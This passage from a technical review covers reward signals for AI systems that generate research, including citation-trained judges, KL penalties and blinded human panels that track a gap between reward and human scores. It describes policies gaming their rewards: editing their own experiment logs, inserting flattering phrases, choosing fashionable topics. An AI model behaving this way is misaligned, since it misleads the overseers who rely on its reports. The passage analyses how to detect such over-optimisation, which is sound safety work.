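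PaperCritic also reads only the manuscript. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes a reviewer with the same limit, trained to keep a log of claims and open questions and to cite log entries for each strength and weakness. Citing evidence makes a review easier to audit, but this reviewer found only 27% of the logical errors planted in a set of papers, compared with 21% for the best alternative.

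Giving the scorer the code and experimental records would help it catch faults that don't show in the manuscript. This access helped the AI auditor in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, but that auditor examined finished projects, and no policy was trying to fool it. A developer who uses records in a reward should have separate software save every run, including discarded ones, because a policy that can edit its own records may learn to produce tidy logs instead of sound experiments.

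### Using later citations

Citations contain information that reviewers can't have. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, first trained a model on peer reviews and then used reinforcement learning to make its ratings match citations. For a paper with *c* citations, the target rating is $\hat c=\min(10,c/5)$, and a rating *r* earns

$$10-1.8\,|r-\hat c|$$

plus a bonus of 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7. A paper with 30 citations has a target of 6, so a rating of 6 earns 10 points and a rating of 8 earns 6.4.

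Rasool and colleagues tested the model on the 1,000 most cited papers in a group that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. Its ratings correlated with citations at 0.776, compared with 0.681 before the citation training and 0.492 for human reviewers. The correlation was only 0.461 on their validation data. The ratings also varied much less than the targets. They averaged 5.4 for the least cited tenth of the 1,000 papers, where the target was about 1, and 6.5 for the most cited tenth, where the target was about 10.

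*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* replaces review scores with a judge trained on citations. The judge learned from 720,341 pairs of papers, each from the same field and year, to predict which paper had more citations from their titles and abstracts alone. When an idea generator is trained, the judge compares every pair of ideas written for the same request, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. By majority vote, three language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas to those it produced before this training 81.5% of the time.

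Most of that improvement didn't depend on citations. When the researchers used the same judge without citation training, the generator still won 73.0% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the votes don't show whether the ideas would have earned more citations.

Citation counts are biased towards popular topics and famous authors, and counting over a short period undervalues unconventional work. Comparing papers from the same field and year reduces the bias towards popular topics, but *ReviewGuard* doesn't adjust for field. A policy could raise predicted citations by choosing fashionable subjects without doing better research.

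### Limiting optimisation

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. In *ReviewGuard*, the correlation with citations on validation data was 0.421 without a penalty, 0.461 with a moderate one and 0.398 with a strong one. These differences are modest, and they come from training a reviewer rather than a system that generates research. *TIGER* used no penalty and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* used one, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for a useful comparison.

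The KL penalty measures how much the policy's writing has changed, regardless of whether the change is bad. If a flattering phrase originally appeared in 1% of papers, learning to use it in all of them can add as little as log 100 ≈ 4.6 to the KL divergence. Redesigning the experiments may change thousands of words and add far more. A strong penalty could therefore favour small tricks over real improvements.

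Refreshing the reward model means collecting human scores for the policy's latest papers and retraining the reward model on them before policy training continues. This corrects mistakes the reward model makes on unfamiliar papers, including high scores for tricks that people recognise, but not biases that the new reviewers share. CycleResearcher, *TIGER* and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* all kept their reward models fixed while the policy changed, so they provide no evidence of how well refreshing works.

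### A human panel that never trains the system

A developer can detect over-optimisation by having people score random samples of the system's papers before and during training, without using those scores as a reward. Let $R_t$ be the reward model's average score at time *t* and $H_t$ the panel's average on the same scale. The important quantity is how much more the reward has risen than the human score:

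$$G_t=(R_t-R_0)-(H_t-H_0)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first papers 5.0 and the panel gives them 4.5. The half-point difference may only mean that the reward model is more lenient. If the scores later rise to 6.0 and 5.3, *G* is 0.2 and the panel sees most of the improvement too. If they then move to 6.5 and 5.2, *G* is 0.8 and the panel's score has started to fall, so the developer should stop and return to the earlier version.

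The panel should score old and new papers together without knowing which are which, so that changing standards don't look like changes in quality. The samples must also be random. If the panel sees only the papers with the highest rewards, ordinary random error will create a gap between the rewards and the panel's scores even without over-optimisation.

A panel of a few dozen people can detect a collapse in quality but is too small to detect a slight improvement. CycleResearcher, for example, gained 0.24 points in training. With the variances fitted to NeurIPS 2014, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size would require about 760 papers from each version, with one review each. Using three reviews per paper would reduce this to about 485 papers from each version but nearly double the number of reviews.

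*TIGER* asked two PhD researchers to choose between its ideas and GPT-4.1's. One preferred *TIGER*'s ideas in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17, which could be due to chance. The same two researchers had provided the ratings for the reward models, and they didn't compare ideas from before and after training, so their choices can't reveal a gap between reward scores and the quality of the ideas.

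A panel that only reads papers may also share the original reviewers' biases. If the policy learns to write in a style that impresses people, the reward and the panel's score will rise together and *G* will stay near zero. To detect this, some experts need to rerun the code, repeat experiments or carry out proposed ideas.

| Reward | Panel that reads papers | Experts who test the work | Likely explanation |
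|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Find improvement | The research is better |
| Rises | Doesn't rise | Find no improvement | The policy exploits errors specific to the reward model |
| Rises | Rises | Find no improvement | The policy exploits a bias that people share |

A panel becomes less independent each time the developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions are equally good and the panel's average for each has a standard error of 0.2 points. The highest average will be about 0.3 points too high by chance. A second panel that had no part in choosing the version can give it an unbiased score.
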